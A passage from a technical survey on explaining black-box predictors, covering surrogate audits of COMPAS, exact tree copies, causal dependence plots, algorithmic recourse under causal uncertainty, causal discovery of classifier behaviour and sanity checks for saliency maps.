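Each feature xᵢ contributes through its own curve hᵢ, which a person can plot, and selected pairs of features can contribute jointly. The auditor subtracts one model's curve from the other's and computes a confidence interval for the difference. Some scores first need rescaling so that equal steps in the score correspond to equal steps in risk.

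The mimic passed two checks on scores with known ingredients. The first score was a published rule for predicting whether someone stopped by the New York police had a weapon. It gave three points for a suspicious object and one each for signs of criminal activity and a bulge in the clothing. The mimic recovered these weights and gave every other feature zero. The second was a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The police had released 16 features and stated that the score used only eight of them. The mimic gave weight to those eight and almost none to the rest, which included race and sex. The outcome model did give weight to the other eight, so they contained information about the outcome that the score did not use.

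Tan and colleagues then audited COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to judge the risk of reoffending. The data came from the news organisation ProPublica. The mimic and the outcome model agreed about the number of previous offences but differed elsewhere:

- The mimic gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, while the actual risk appeared to be highest at those ages.
- It gave African Americans a higher risk than the outcomes warranted, and white people a lower one.
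- It gave women a higher risk than the outcomes warranted, and men a lower one.

These findings are much less certain than the results of the two checks. Only 3% of the people in the data were between 18 and 20, and 19% were women. The recorded outcomes may reflect discrimination. Above all, the mimic copied COMPAS poorly, typically missing its score by two points on a ten-point scale. A random forest, a more flexible model that averages many trees, did no better.

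The likely reason, based on a separate test, is that COMPAS uses information that ProPublica did not have. If a score uses a feature that is missing from the file and helps to predict the outcome, both models should tend to go wrong on the same people. The two models' errors had a small but clear positive correlation for COMPAS, between 0.10 and 0.13, and a correlation close to zero for the other scores. If the features missing for COMPAS are related to race, the mimic will give race some of their weight.

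### Exact copies and their size

All the surrogates so far are approximations, but an exact copy is possible for an ensemble of decision trees. Each split in the trees compares a feature with a threshold, and together the thresholds divide the input space into a finite number of boxes. The ensemble's output is constant within each box, so a single tree can give the same output for every possible input. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) presents an algorithm that finds the smallest such tree by working out the best tree for small regions, storing the results and combining them into trees for larger regions.

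The exact tree can be much bigger than the ensemble, depending partly on the kinds of test it can contain. Suppose nine trees each test a different yes-or-no feature and decide by majority vote. Together they have 18 leaves. A single tree that tests one feature at a time must continue until one side has five votes, which can happen in 252 ways, each with its own leaf. A tree in TREPAN's format would need only one test, which checks whether at least five of the nine conditions hold.

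Vidal and colleagues tested the algorithm on forests of ten shallow trees for six datasets. These are the average leaf counts, and the counts for the breast cancer data, where they grew the most.

| Model | Average leaves | Leaves on breast cancer data |
|---|---|---|
| Original forest, all trees together | 51.2 | 61.1 |
| Exact tree with the fewest levels | 567.0 | 2,279.4 |
| Exact tree with the fewest leaves | 227.1 | 890.1 |
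| Tree with the fewest levels, after pruning | 32.8 | 35.9 |

Pruning removes every branch that no training example reaches. Some of these branches describe impossible people, such as pregnant men. Average accuracy barely changed, falling from 0.804 to 0.803. But the pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest outside the training data. If an auditor asks what the forest would do with an unusual combination of features, the branch that covered it may well have been removed.

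Finding the smallest exact tree and checking whether a given tree is an exact copy are both NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. Running time grew exponentially with the number of features. Vidal and colleagues think neural networks are generally too strongly non-linear to copy exactly.

### High fidelity, wrong conclusions

A surrogate may copy most of a network's behaviour but lose the predictive accuracy that made the network worth using. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) compares three models that predict medical insurance costs: a linear model fitted to the data, a neural network, and a linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs. The surrogate's fidelity to the network, measured as R², was 0.92. Against actual costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, the ordinary linear model 0.78 and the surrogate 0.67. The ordinary linear model would therefore have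 been a better guide to what drives costs than the surrogate.

The gap is large enough to treat with caution. If both linear models were least-squares fits to the same cases, the surrogate's extra error would equal the part of the network's errors that a linear formula could predict. That part would be 0.11 of the network's remaining 0.13, so a linear correction would raise the network's score to 0.98. Some of the gap may come from how Eshbaugh fitted the models or from differences between training and test cases.

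Another of his experiments used California house prices. He trained the models on the middle 80% of the income range and tested them there and on both extremes. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle and the top tenth, but the surrogate predicted prices worse than the network in the middle and better in the top tenth. Fidelity didn't reveal this reversal because it measures how closely the surrogate matches the network, not how accurately either predicts prices.

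Agreement on outputs can also mislead researchers about the predictor itself. Many researchers study open language models, whose internals anyone can inspect, hoping to learn about closed ones. The open model serves as a surrogate, although nobody trained it to copy the closed one. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested this practice on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text. They recorded how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other, then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much that preference changed. They call this change the sentence's attribution.

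For each pair of models, they measured agreement as the share of variation in one model's figures that a linear function of the other's could explain. Median agreement was 0.718 for preferences and 0.451 for attributions. When they deleted single words instead of sentences, agreement on attributions fell to 0.168. Across seven test settings, agreement was higher on predictions than on attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons.

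The open models had very similar attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on the others, with a median agreement of 0.904. But one model's attention accounted for almost none of another's attributions, about 0.002.

One check weakens the main finding that models agree less on attributions than on predictions. Two models can agree on predictions simply because both answer most questions correctly, so the check separated questions by their correct answer. When the correct answer was yes, median agreement was 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions. When it was no, the medians were 0.407 and 0.429. Agreement on attributions was modest by any of these measures, but it was not always lower than agreement on predictions.

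Open surrogates worked best where the evidence was concentrated. On the one-third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen 2.5-14B identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o's answer in 82% of cases, compared with 63% for picking sentences by word overlap and 29% for chance. On the other questions, Qwen succeeded 47% of the time. The method needs access to a model's output probabilities, so Chlenski and colleagues could not test the Claude or GPT-5 families.

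### Whether to explain black boxes at all

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use readable models for decisions such as parole and medical treatment, rather than justify those decisions with surrogates. A surrogate that matched the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary, so any surrogate that people need must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, a person affected by a decision cannot tell whether theirs is among the 10% it gets wrong.

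Rudin's deeper objection is that a surrogate with the right outputs may use the wrong features. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a surrogate can use race to reproduce a score that was computed without it. She proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

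Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes predict better when the data have meaningful features, such as a criminal record. A three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. With that many inputs, a typing error rate of 1% would put a mistake in more than half of all forms. In her work on New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, while reading the models exposed faults in the data, which led to larger gains. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she has proposed that nobody be allowed to use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives without proving that no readable model is about as accurate.

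Evidence from other researchers supports her on this kind of data. In the four audits by Tan and colleagues, additive models predicted outcomes about as well as random forests did. Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that many different models often have nearly the same accuracy, so a developer can frequently choose a readable one without losing accuracy. Exact tree copies contradict her literal claim that perfect fidelity is impossible, but they fit her reasoning, since anyone with a readable exact copy could discard the forest.

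Her case is weaker for images, sound and language. She argues that even image classifiers can be made partly readable without losing accuracy, but Frosst and Hinton's tree made about four times as many errors on handwritten digits as the network it was trained to imitate. Ribeiro and colleagues had already argued for methods that explain any model, because many of the best classifiers are not readable and using the same method lets people compare models. Vidal and Ferry also see a role for after-the-fact explanations where a transparent design is not feasible, but they warn that these can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation.

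Rudin's remedy is also available only to those who choose the model, and a defendant's lawyer has to deal with the score the court uses. But Rudin's objection to ProPublica's surrogate suggests a more direct test. Anyone who could run the same defendant's record through COMPAS twice, changing only the recorded race, could see whether the score changes without fitting a surrogate.

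## Running a causal model's scenarios through a predictor

Changing only the race recorded in a defendant's file would not reveal whether race also affects the COMPAS score through other entries, such as past arrests, because those entries stay fixed. To trace such indirect effects, a researcher needs a causal model of the input features. The researcher can then simulate how changing one feature would alter the others and run the resulting case through the predictor.

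### Income, savings and a credit score

Suppose that a lender's predictor computes a score from income and savings, both in thousands of pounds:

score = 0.2 × income + 0.4 × savings

Suppose also that people save half of their income, plus or minus a personal amount U₂. The causal model of the features is then:

- Income ← U₁
- Savings ← 0.5 × Income + U₂

One applicant has an income of 40 and savings of 25, so her U₂ is 5. The table gives her score now and after her income rises by 10.

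| | Income | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40 | 25 | 18 |
| Higher income, savings held fixed | 50 | 25 | 20 |
| Higher income, savings respond | 50 | 30 | 22 |

The increase of 2 is the direct effect of income on the score, and the increase of 4 is the total effect. Both figures are correct for the predictor, but they suit different purposes. If a clerk had typed her income as 40 when it was 50, correcting the form would add 2, since the typing error didn't affect her savings. A real pay rise from 40 to 50 would add 4 once her savings had risen too.

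### Causal Dependence Plots

Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2024), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, extend this calculation to a whole dataset:

1. Add the predictor's output to the causal model as one more variable, with the predictor itself as its equation. The real outcome can be left out.
2. Choose a feature and a range of values for it.
3. For each person and each value, set the feature to that value and simulate the person's other features by abduction, action and prediction.
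4. Run the simulated features through the predictor.
5. Draw a curve through each person's outputs, and plot the average of the curves.

The result is a total dependence plot. For a natural direct dependence plot, the researcher resets every other feature that the change affected to its observed value before running the predictor. In the lending example, the total dependence line rises by 0.4 for each extra thousand of income, and the direct line rises by 0.2. The individual curves are worth keeping because a flat average can hide a feature that raises the output for some people and lowers it for others.

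Partial dependence plots are an older and more common tool that needs no causal model. They replace one feature in every row with a chosen value, leave the rest of the row alone and average the predictor's outputs. Loftus and colleagues prove that this gives exactly the natural direct dependence plot, because resetting the other features after the causal model has changed them leaves the original row with one entry replaced. A partial dependence plot therefore has a valid causal reading, but only as a direct effect on the predictor's output. Sometimes even that reading makes no sense, since nobody can change a country's GDP while holding both its population and its GDP per head fixed.

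The choice of plot can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network on measurements of proteins in human cells to predict one protein, p44/42, from others, including PKA. As PKA rose, the prediction fell when they held the other proteins fixed, as a partial dependence plot does, but rose when they let the proteins downstream of PKA respond. A biologist who saw only the partial dependence plot would wrongly expect raising PKA in an experiment to lower p44/42, even if the network and the causal model were both perfect.

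A causal model can also show how a variable affects the output of a predictor that never receives it as an input. Smoking has no direct effect on the output of the insurer's predictor, but it affects the output indirectly by staining fingers. The average output would be 16.8% if everyone smoked and 5.2% if nobody did, a total effect of more than 11 percentage points. Auditors can use the same calculation to look for discrimination in a score that omits race or sex.

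A predictor examined this way can still be wrong about the world. In a simulation by Loftus and colleagues, parental income raised graduates' salaries through school funding but lowered them directly. A random forest trained on these data learned a positive direct effect instead. Its errors showed no trend when the researchers plotted them against parental income or school funding. A trend appeared only when they used the causal model to change parental income and simulated both the actual salary and the prediction. This check requires a causal model that includes the outcome.

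### Advice for people who have been refused

The difference between direct and total effects matters most when someone acts on an explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people how their data would have had to differ for them to get another decision. A rejected borrower with an income of £30,000 might learn that £45,000 would have been enough, with everything else unchanged. To find such statements, they search for the input x′ that minimises:

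λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here x is the person's actual data and y′ is the desired output. The search raises the weight λ until the output is close enough to y′. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k typically varies, so a change counts for less in a feature that varies widely. Adding up absolute differences favours solutions that change only a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

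The nearest input may be one that nobody could reach. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For one black student with an exam score of 28, the nearest input with an average prediction had a score of 33.5 and a different race. This is good evidence that the network uses race, and useless as advice. (An explanation that leaves race alone would not have cleared the network, since it describes only some of what the output depends on.)

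Excluding race from the search is easy. It is harder to deal with features that affect one another, which is the subject of Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*. Recourse here means the actions by which a person can get an unfavourable decision reversed. They replace the search for the nearest input with a search for the cheapest action:

- Nearest input: minimise distance(x, x′), where x′ gets the desired decision.
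- Cheapest action: minimise cost(A), where x_A gets the desired decision.

Here x_A is all the features the person would have after action A, including its side effects. If the person doesn't act on a feature and its background term is additive, the feature's new value is its old value plus the change due to its causes. The applicant's savings after the pay rise are 25 + (0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 40) = 30.

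Suppose the lender requires a score of 22 and the applicant asks what income she needs. Holding savings fixed gives an answer of 60, but an income of 50 would be enough, so she would be told to raise her income by twice as much as necessary.

Ignoring side effects can also produce advice that achieves nothing. Karimi and colleagues describe a team choosing a site for a rice paddy on land where every 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by 1°C. If a predictor of yield adds one point per 100 metres and one point per degree, the nearest input with two more points could be a field 200 metres higher at the same temperature. But a field 200 metres higher on this land would be two degrees colder, so it would gain no points.

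The result also depends on the type of action. The operation do(Savings = 30) stops savings from depending on income, but someone who receives a gift of 5 from relatives normally keeps saving from their income. If the applicant receives both the gift and a pay rise of 5, her savings reach 32.5 and her score 22. Modelling the gift as do(Savings = 30) holds her savings at 30 and would put her score at 21, so she would be refused.

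Karimi and colleagues compared the two kinds of advice on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man refused a loan of $1,938, the nearest input that would be accepted was the same man at 38. The easiest action was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which they counted as 42% less effort. Across 50 rejected people, acting on the nearest input took on average 39% more effort with one classifier and 65% more with another. Their method could not have required more effort, because it searches every feasible action, including acting on the nearest input. The size of the difference depends on how they measured effort and on a causal model whose linear equations they fitted to the data and then treated as true.

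Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out a causal model because accurate ones are difficult to build and to explain to the public, and because people can use simpler counterfactuals to check their records for mistakes. Holding other features fixed is correct for that check. Karimi and colleagues reply that advice without a causal model still makes a causal assumption, either that the features do not affect one another or that people can hold them fixed without effort. The reply is convincing for advice, but a doubtful causal model will not necessarily give better advice than none.

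### When the causal model is wrong

Suppose that income has no effect on savings, and the two rise together only because wealthy families help their children with both. The lender's records could look the same. But a pay rise of 10 would then add only 2 to the applicant's score, so if she followed the advice, she would reach 20 and be refused again. Loftus and colleagues show in a simulation that a wrong causal model can produce misleading plots even for a predictor that has captured the true relationships.

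One remedy is to vary the assumptions and see how much the answer changes. If each extra pound of income adds b pounds to savings, the pay rise adds 2 + 4b to the score, so any b between 0 and 0.5 gives an answer between 2 and 4. Loftus and colleagues draw such ranges as bands on their plots. They also try several causal graphs. For one breast cancer dataset, an algorithm that learns graphs from data could not determine the direction of the link between cell size and cell shape. They drew the plots with the arrow each way and with no arrow, and the estimated total effect of cell shape on a classifier's output depended noticeably on the choice. The range of answers depends on which assumptions are tried, and it excludes the true answer if they are all wrong in the same way.

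Even the correct causal graph is not enough to guarantee that advice will work for an individual. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, using two models that, like the two versions of the smoking model, make the same predictions for all observations and experiments but differ for individuals. For one person, they predict values at opposite ends of a variable's range. The exception is an action that changes only features that affect no other feature, because the predictor alone then determines the result.

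They therefore recommend leaving a margin for error. One of their methods averages over many possible equations and accepts an action only if the expected output exceeds the threshold by a multiple of its standard deviation. Another estimates the action's average effect on similar people instead of its effect on the individual. They tested both in a simulated loan market with seven features, where they knew the true equations and gave every method the correct graph. The table shows how often the recommended action actually changed the decision, and the average size of the recommended change relative to the features' ranges.

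| Basis for the advice | Success, linear classifier | Success, neural network | Success, random forest | Cost, linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15.8% |
| Fitted linear equations | 19% | 80% | 94% | 15.4% |
| Average over many equations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18.0% |
| Average effect on similar people | 94% | 95% | 100% | 23.7% |

The fitted linear equations probably did so badly in the first column because the lowest-cost action only just crosses the threshold, so a small overestimate of its effects is enough to make it fail. The margin prevented this but raised the cost moderately.

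Hidden common causes, such as family wealth, need a different approach. *Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects* (von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) computes the best and worst results compatible with the data. The method works for features with a limited number of values. If income is either low or high and a person either has savings or doesn't, there are only four ways savings can respond to income: a person always saves, never saves, saves only on a high income or saves only on a low one. The method considers every mixture of these four types of people that would produce the observed data.

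Suppose that 80% of people with high incomes and 30% of people with low incomes have savings, and consider a woman with a low income and no savings. She either would never save or would save only on a high income. If nothing hidden affects both income and savings, the proportion of each type of person is the same at both income levels, and those who would save only on a high income make up between 50% and 70% of the population. Dividing by the 70% of people who would have no savings on a low income gives a chance of between 71% and 100% that she would save on a high income. If hidden causes can have any influence, the chance could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

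Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest recommending the action that takes the least effort among those whose lower bound exceeds the threshold. This guarantees success only on average, and it may leave many people with no advice. The computation also quickly becomes impractical, since a yes-or-no feature with five yes-or-no causes can respond to them in more than four billion ways.

These methods for giving advice still assume the graph is known. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) drops that assumption. It computes a person's counterfactual under each of several candidate graphs and searches for an action that works under all of them. A less strict version gives some graphs more weight than others. If income affects savings in one graph but not in the other, a pay rise of 10 succeeds for the lender's applicant only under the first graph. Adding 10 to her savings brings her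 to 22 under both.

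## Learning a causal model of a predictor's behaviour

Methods for advising rejected applicants start from a causal graph of the predictor's inputs, or at least from several candidate graphs. That is impractical when the predictor classifies photographs, because nobody can draw a useful causal graph of pixels. Researchers can instead try to use data to learn a causal model whose variables are the predictor's output and features that people can name.

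### Learning a graph without seeing inside the predictor

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, describe a method for auditors who can run cases through a predictor but can't inspect it:

1. Choose features that people can recognise, such as the pattern on a bird's wing, and label each image with them.
2. Run the images through the predictor and record its outputs.
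3. Give the labels and outputs to a causal discovery algorithm, which infers a graph from the statistical associations among them.

The only causal knowledge they add is that the output does not cause any of the features, because classifying a photograph of a bird does not change the bird.

When an analyst works with named features, a hidden factor can create a misleading association between a feature and the output. This cannot happen with pixels, because anything that affects the output must do so through them. Suppose a classifier recognises a species by its red wings and ignores beaks, but birds of that species also have curved beaks. Curved beaks will then be associated with the output although they have no effect on it. If the analyst has labelled wing colour, the data will show that beaks make no difference among birds with the same wing colour, but if not, the beak can look like a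 cause.

An analyst can rarely be sure that a list of features is complete, so Sani and colleagues use an algorithm called FCI, which allows for hidden common causes. Its graphs can contain three kinds of edge between a feature and the output.

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Feature → output | The feature is a cause of the output, directly or through other variables |
| Feature ↔ output | The feature is not a cause; something hidden affects both |
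| Feature ∘→ output | The feature may be a cause, but a hidden common cause could also explain the association |

FCI begins with an edge between every pair of variables. It deletes an edge if the two variables are statistically independent, either in all the data or among cases that agree on certain other variables. It then applies rules that use the pattern of independence to place arrowheads on the remaining edges.

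A simulation shows how this can separate a cause of the output from a feature that is only associated with it. Sani and colleagues generated images of horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and triangles, in which both circles and horizontal bars made triangles more likely. They built a classifier whose output depended only on the two kinds of bar, then left horizontal bars off the list of features. Triangles were still associated with the output, because horizontal bars affected both. FCI correctly placed a ↔ edge between triangles and the output, and marked vertical bars as a possible cause.

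Circles make triangles more common, so if triangles affected the output, circles would be associated with it too. Circles were not associated with the output, so the association between triangles and the output had to come from something missing from the list.

The researchers then applied the method to a network that sorted photographs of birds into nine groups with 86.6% accuracy. They ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data and counted how often it identified each of 26 features as a cause or possible cause. It identified wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape most often. For comparison, they ran LIME and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs using a formula from game theory. Both highlighted regions of the image, but highlighting a wing cannot show whether its shape or its pattern matters.

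In another experiment, a network diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays with 74.5% accuracy. The features were seven findings from radiologists' reports. The most stable possible causes of the network's diagnoses were collapsed lung tissue, fluid around the lungs and infiltration (abnormal material within the lung tissue).

These results are plausible, but they cannot be checked further because nobody knows the true causes of either network's outputs. The counts also combine → and ∘→ edges, so a high count does not rule out a hidden common cause. In the X-ray data, half of the 240 images came from patients whose reports listed no findings, so all seven features were absent from every image without pneumonia. A finding can therefore be associated with the output of any reasonably accurate classifier, even one that does not use it.

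Editing an image gives more direct evidence when it is feasible. Sani and colleagues recount how Google's image-labelling service gave the label "gun" to a thermometer held in a dark-skinned hand. When someone crudely recoloured the skin light beige, the label changed to "monocular". Changing the shape of a bird's wing without altering the rest of the photograph is much harder.

### Finding concepts inside the network

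Labelling every image by hand takes a lot of work. Sani and colleagues looked for ways to extract features automatically but found none that suited their purpose, partly because the extracted features often meant nothing to people. In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) had tried to extract features automatically from a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute for each image.

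They used autoencoders, small networks that compress their input into a code and then reconstruct the input from that code. They trained three or four for each classifier, at different depths, with a loss of this form:

loss = λ₁ × |â − a| + λ₂ × KL(r(a) ‖ r(â)) + λ₃ × penalty

Here a is the layer's activations, â is the reconstruction, and r is the rest of the classifier. KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, here the classifier's outputs with the original and the reconstructed activations. This term had by far the greatest weight, so the reconstruction could alter the activations as long as the classification stayed the same. The penalty favoured codes with few active parts, each covering a smooth area of the image. The code is a set of small maps, each showing where a candidate concept appears.

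Harradon and colleagues then intervened on the codes by setting each map to zero with probability 0.1 for each image, and recorded what happened to the later maps and the output. They altered codes because changing activations directly could produce combinations that no real image would cause. Finally, they averaged each map, classed the average as high or low, and fitted a Bayesian network, a graph with a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. They based the graph's arrows on the classifier's structure instead of learning them from data, so each layer's concepts depend on all the concepts in the layer before.

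To measure a concept's effect, they compared an intervention with no intervention:

effect = P(output | do(concept = c)) − P(output)

Suppose the Bayesian network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 80% when a concept is set to high and 55% without intervention. The concept's effect is then 25 percentage points in an image where it is high. In a pedestrian detector, a concept that seemed to follow the outline of a person had an average effect of 9.7 points, and one that seemed to detect feet had an effect of less than 0.1 points.

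The words "outline" and "feet" are people's interpretations of images with similar maps. Averaging a map also discards position, so the model can't distinguish a head above a body from a head beside one. Harradon and colleagues reported no figure for how accurately the Bayesian network reproduces the classifier's outputs, so there is little basis for judging whether its effects are right.

### Distilling a classifier into a causal model

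*DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) combined distillation with a structural causal model. Users must give the student model the classifier's score for each case, labels for a set of named concepts, and a causal graph, which can come from experts or a discovery algorithm. In an online fraud task, the concepts included "suspicious device" and "good customer history".

One part of the student is a neural network that takes the original input and estimates a background variable uₖ for each concept k. The other part is a set of equations that follow the graph:

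ĉₖ = σ(bₖ + σ⁻¹(uₖ) + Σⱼ wⱼₖ × σ⁻¹(ĉⱼ))

The sum runs over the direct causes of concept k. The weight wⱼₖ is the strength of the arrow from concept j to concept k, bₖ is a constant, and σ⁻¹ is the inverse of σ, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The equation for the estimated score has the same form but no background variable of its own. The global version of the student uses the same weights for every case, while in the local version another network computes new weights for each case, with the classifier's actual score as one of its inputs.

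The training loss has three terms:

loss = H(y, ŷ) + β × H(c, ĉ) + γ × D

H is the cross-entropy. The first term, the distillation loss, penalises differences between the classifier's score y and the student's estimate ŷ. The concept loss does the same for the concept labels. D measures dependence between the background variables, which would suggest a common cause missing from the graph. To estimate D, a separate network learns to tell real sets of background values from shuffled sets that mix values from different cases. The less reliably it does this, the closer the variables are to independence.

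To find how much a concept contributes to a score, Moreira and colleagues use abduction, action and prediction to estimate the score with the concept present or absent, then subtract the original estimate. They call the result a total concept effect, but it is a direct effect because their procedure holds the other concepts fixed.

The student was tested on classifiers that detected warblers in photographs and fraud in online orders. Fidelity here is 100% minus the average absolute difference between the student's score and the classifier's.

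| Student | Fidelity, warblers | Fidelity, fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model, global weights | 94.3% | 96.6% |
| Causal model, local weights | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Concepts but no causal graph | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 96.3% | 97.9% |

The local version had the highest fidelity largely because it receives the score it is supposed to reproduce. The global figures are fairer, but they look better than they are because only 12.6% of the birds were warblers. If the classifier's average score was close to that, a student that always output zero would have had a fidelity of about 87%.

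Fidelity also provides almost no evidence that the arrows between concepts are correct. On the bird data, global students whose graphs came from three discovery algorithms had fidelity between 92.8% and 94.3%, while one whose graph had no arrows between concepts had 93.8%. The loss does not compare the student with the classifier after an intervention, a comparison central to training Causal Proxy Models.

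### Missing concepts, bad labels and wrong assumptions

The insurer's predictor, which uses only finger colour, illustrates the effect of omitting a concept. Suppose that half of smokers and half of non-smokers drink tea, and that everyone who smokes or drinks tea has stained teeth. An analyst records tea drinking and tooth staining but overlooks finger colour and smoking. The table gives the predictor's average output for each group.

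| | Clean teeth | Stained teeth |
|---|---|---|
| No tea | 5.2% | 16.8% |
| Tea | (nobody) | 11.0% |

Neither stained teeth nor tea affects the output, but an analyst who assumes that the list is complete would naturally conclude that stained teeth raise it and tea lowers it. People with stained teeth who don't drink tea must be smokers, so they usually have yellow fingers, whereas only half of the tea drinkers smoke.

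FCI can avoid both errors. The average output is 11% for both tea drinkers and non-drinkers, so FCI draws no edge between tea and the output. Tea stains teeth but is unrelated to the output, so stained teeth cannot be a cause of the output, and FCI draws teeth ↔ output. If the analyst had not recorded tea drinking and had data only on teeth and the output, the most definite edge FCI could draw would be teeth ∘→ output.

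The DiConStruct student has no edge for a hidden common cause, and Moreira and colleagues state that their concepts must be complete. A high fidelity score does not show that they are, because the student estimates each concept from the whole input. It could let its value for "stained teeth" vary with finger colour and still reproduce the insurer's output. Moreira and colleagues expect their design to reduce this kind of leakage but did not measure it. Harradon and colleagues' autoencoders offer some protection against omissions, because a code that loses something important will change the classification, but their later step of reducing each map to high or low has no such check.

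Wrong labels cause similar trouble, because a badly measured concept is partly missing from the data. In the fraud task, analysts labelled about 2,600 transactions, and models trained on most of these transactions then labelled the others. On average, each of the six concepts was present in 18% of the analysts' transactions, so always answering "absent" would be right about 82% of the time. The DiConStruct students were right 82% to 83% of the time. Accuracy is a crude measure for rare concepts, and a network trained only to predict the concepts ranked transactions better than chance. Even so, an explanation that cites a "suspicious device" is weak if the student is barely more accurate on that concept than a model that always answers "absent".

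Causal discovery adds its own assumptions. FCI assumes faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the structure of the causal graph makes them so. Suppose a higher income raises a lender's score by 2 points directly but also leads people to take on debts that lower it by 2. Income and the score would be unrelated in the data, and FCI would delete the edge between them, even though income affects the score when debts are held fixed. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but in a sample as small as 240 X-rays, a weak effect can be just as hard to detect.

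### Whether explanation requires the true causal model

Karimi argues that difficulties like these are unavoidable because every question about explaining AI is a causal question. He lists six: what explains the data's distribution, what factors generate the data, how the predictor turns inputs into outputs, how its internal mechanisms work, why it made a given decision, and why that decision would have differed for another input. He claims that the true structural causal model is both sufficient and necessary for answering each of them.

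Sufficiency follows almost directly from the definition of a structural causal model, but Karimi's theorem also assumes that there are no unmeasured common causes. Sani and colleagues set out to avoid that assumption.

For necessity, Karimi argues that any model that differs from the true one in an equation, or in the distribution of its background variables, must get at least one of the six questions wrong. The proof assumes that the six questions can tell any two models apart, which is almost the conclusion itself. In the smoking model, for example, replacing U₃ with 1 − U₃ changes the equation for cancer. But because U₃ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the new model gives the same answers about every survey, experiment and counterfactual for a person with a known record. Karimi could reply that the question about what generates the data asks for the exact equations.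 The theorem would then be true, but only because any model with different equations would get that question wrong by definition.

The theorem also concerns all six questions together. Someone who wants to know whether the insurer's predictor uses finger colour can change the colour and see whether the output changes, without knowing what causes cancer. Karimi largely accepts this, writing that explanations based on correlation may be enough for detecting patterns, biases or anomalies, and that the causal knowledge required depends on what the user wants to do.

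Karimi also considers the objection that his proposal replaces one hard problem with another, because the data needed for causal discovery can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and even unlimited data may leave several graphs possible. Another objection is that people often reason about objects and forces, and it is hard to express questions such as what would have happened if an object had not been there with a fixed set of variables. He suggests causal models at several levels of detail as a response but regards this as unsettled.

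He defends the ideal on practical grounds. He argues that partial causal models are still useful because a change in circumstances usually alters one mechanism and leaves the others intact. And if researchers agree that the causal model is the target, they can measure how close a method comes to it. Of the experiments by Sani, Harradon, Moreira and their colleagues, only the one with simulated shapes allowed this measurement, because the true causes of the output were known.

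## Testing whether an explanation depends on the model and predicts its behaviour

When nobody knows what a predictor's outputs depend on, researchers can't compare an explanation with the truth. They can still apply sanity checks, which are tests that any sound explanation must pass. In one kind, they alter the predictor and check whether the explanation changes too. In another, they keep the predictor fixed, alter the input and check whether the new output matches the prediction made from the explanation.

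### Randomising weights and labels

Checks that alter the predictor became well known through saliency maps, which are pictures showing how much each part of an image matters to a classifier. The simplest saliency map is the gradient:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

S is the classifier's score for a class, so the map shows how fast the score would change if each pixel of the image x became slightly brighter. Gradient maps look noisy, and researchers have developed several methods to improve on them. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it carries the gradient back through the network, which gives a much sharper picture. GradCAM uses the network's last convolutional layer and marks broad regions instead of individual pixels. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank one and the real one, then multiplies the average by the pixel values.

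In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether these maps depend on what a network has learned. They randomised the weights of the layer nearest the output, then those of the layer below it as well, and so on until every layer was random. After each step, they recomputed the map for the same image and measured its similarity to the original. They used Inception v3, a large network that classifies photographs, and small networks that classify digits and clothing. They also randomised single layers while keeping the trained weights in the others, with similar results.

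Gradient and GradCAM maps changed as the network's trained weights were replaced with random ones. Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed, and neither did those of Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and GradCAM maps together. If a network with random weights produces the same map for an image of a bird as a trained one, the map can't help explain why the trained network recognised the bird.

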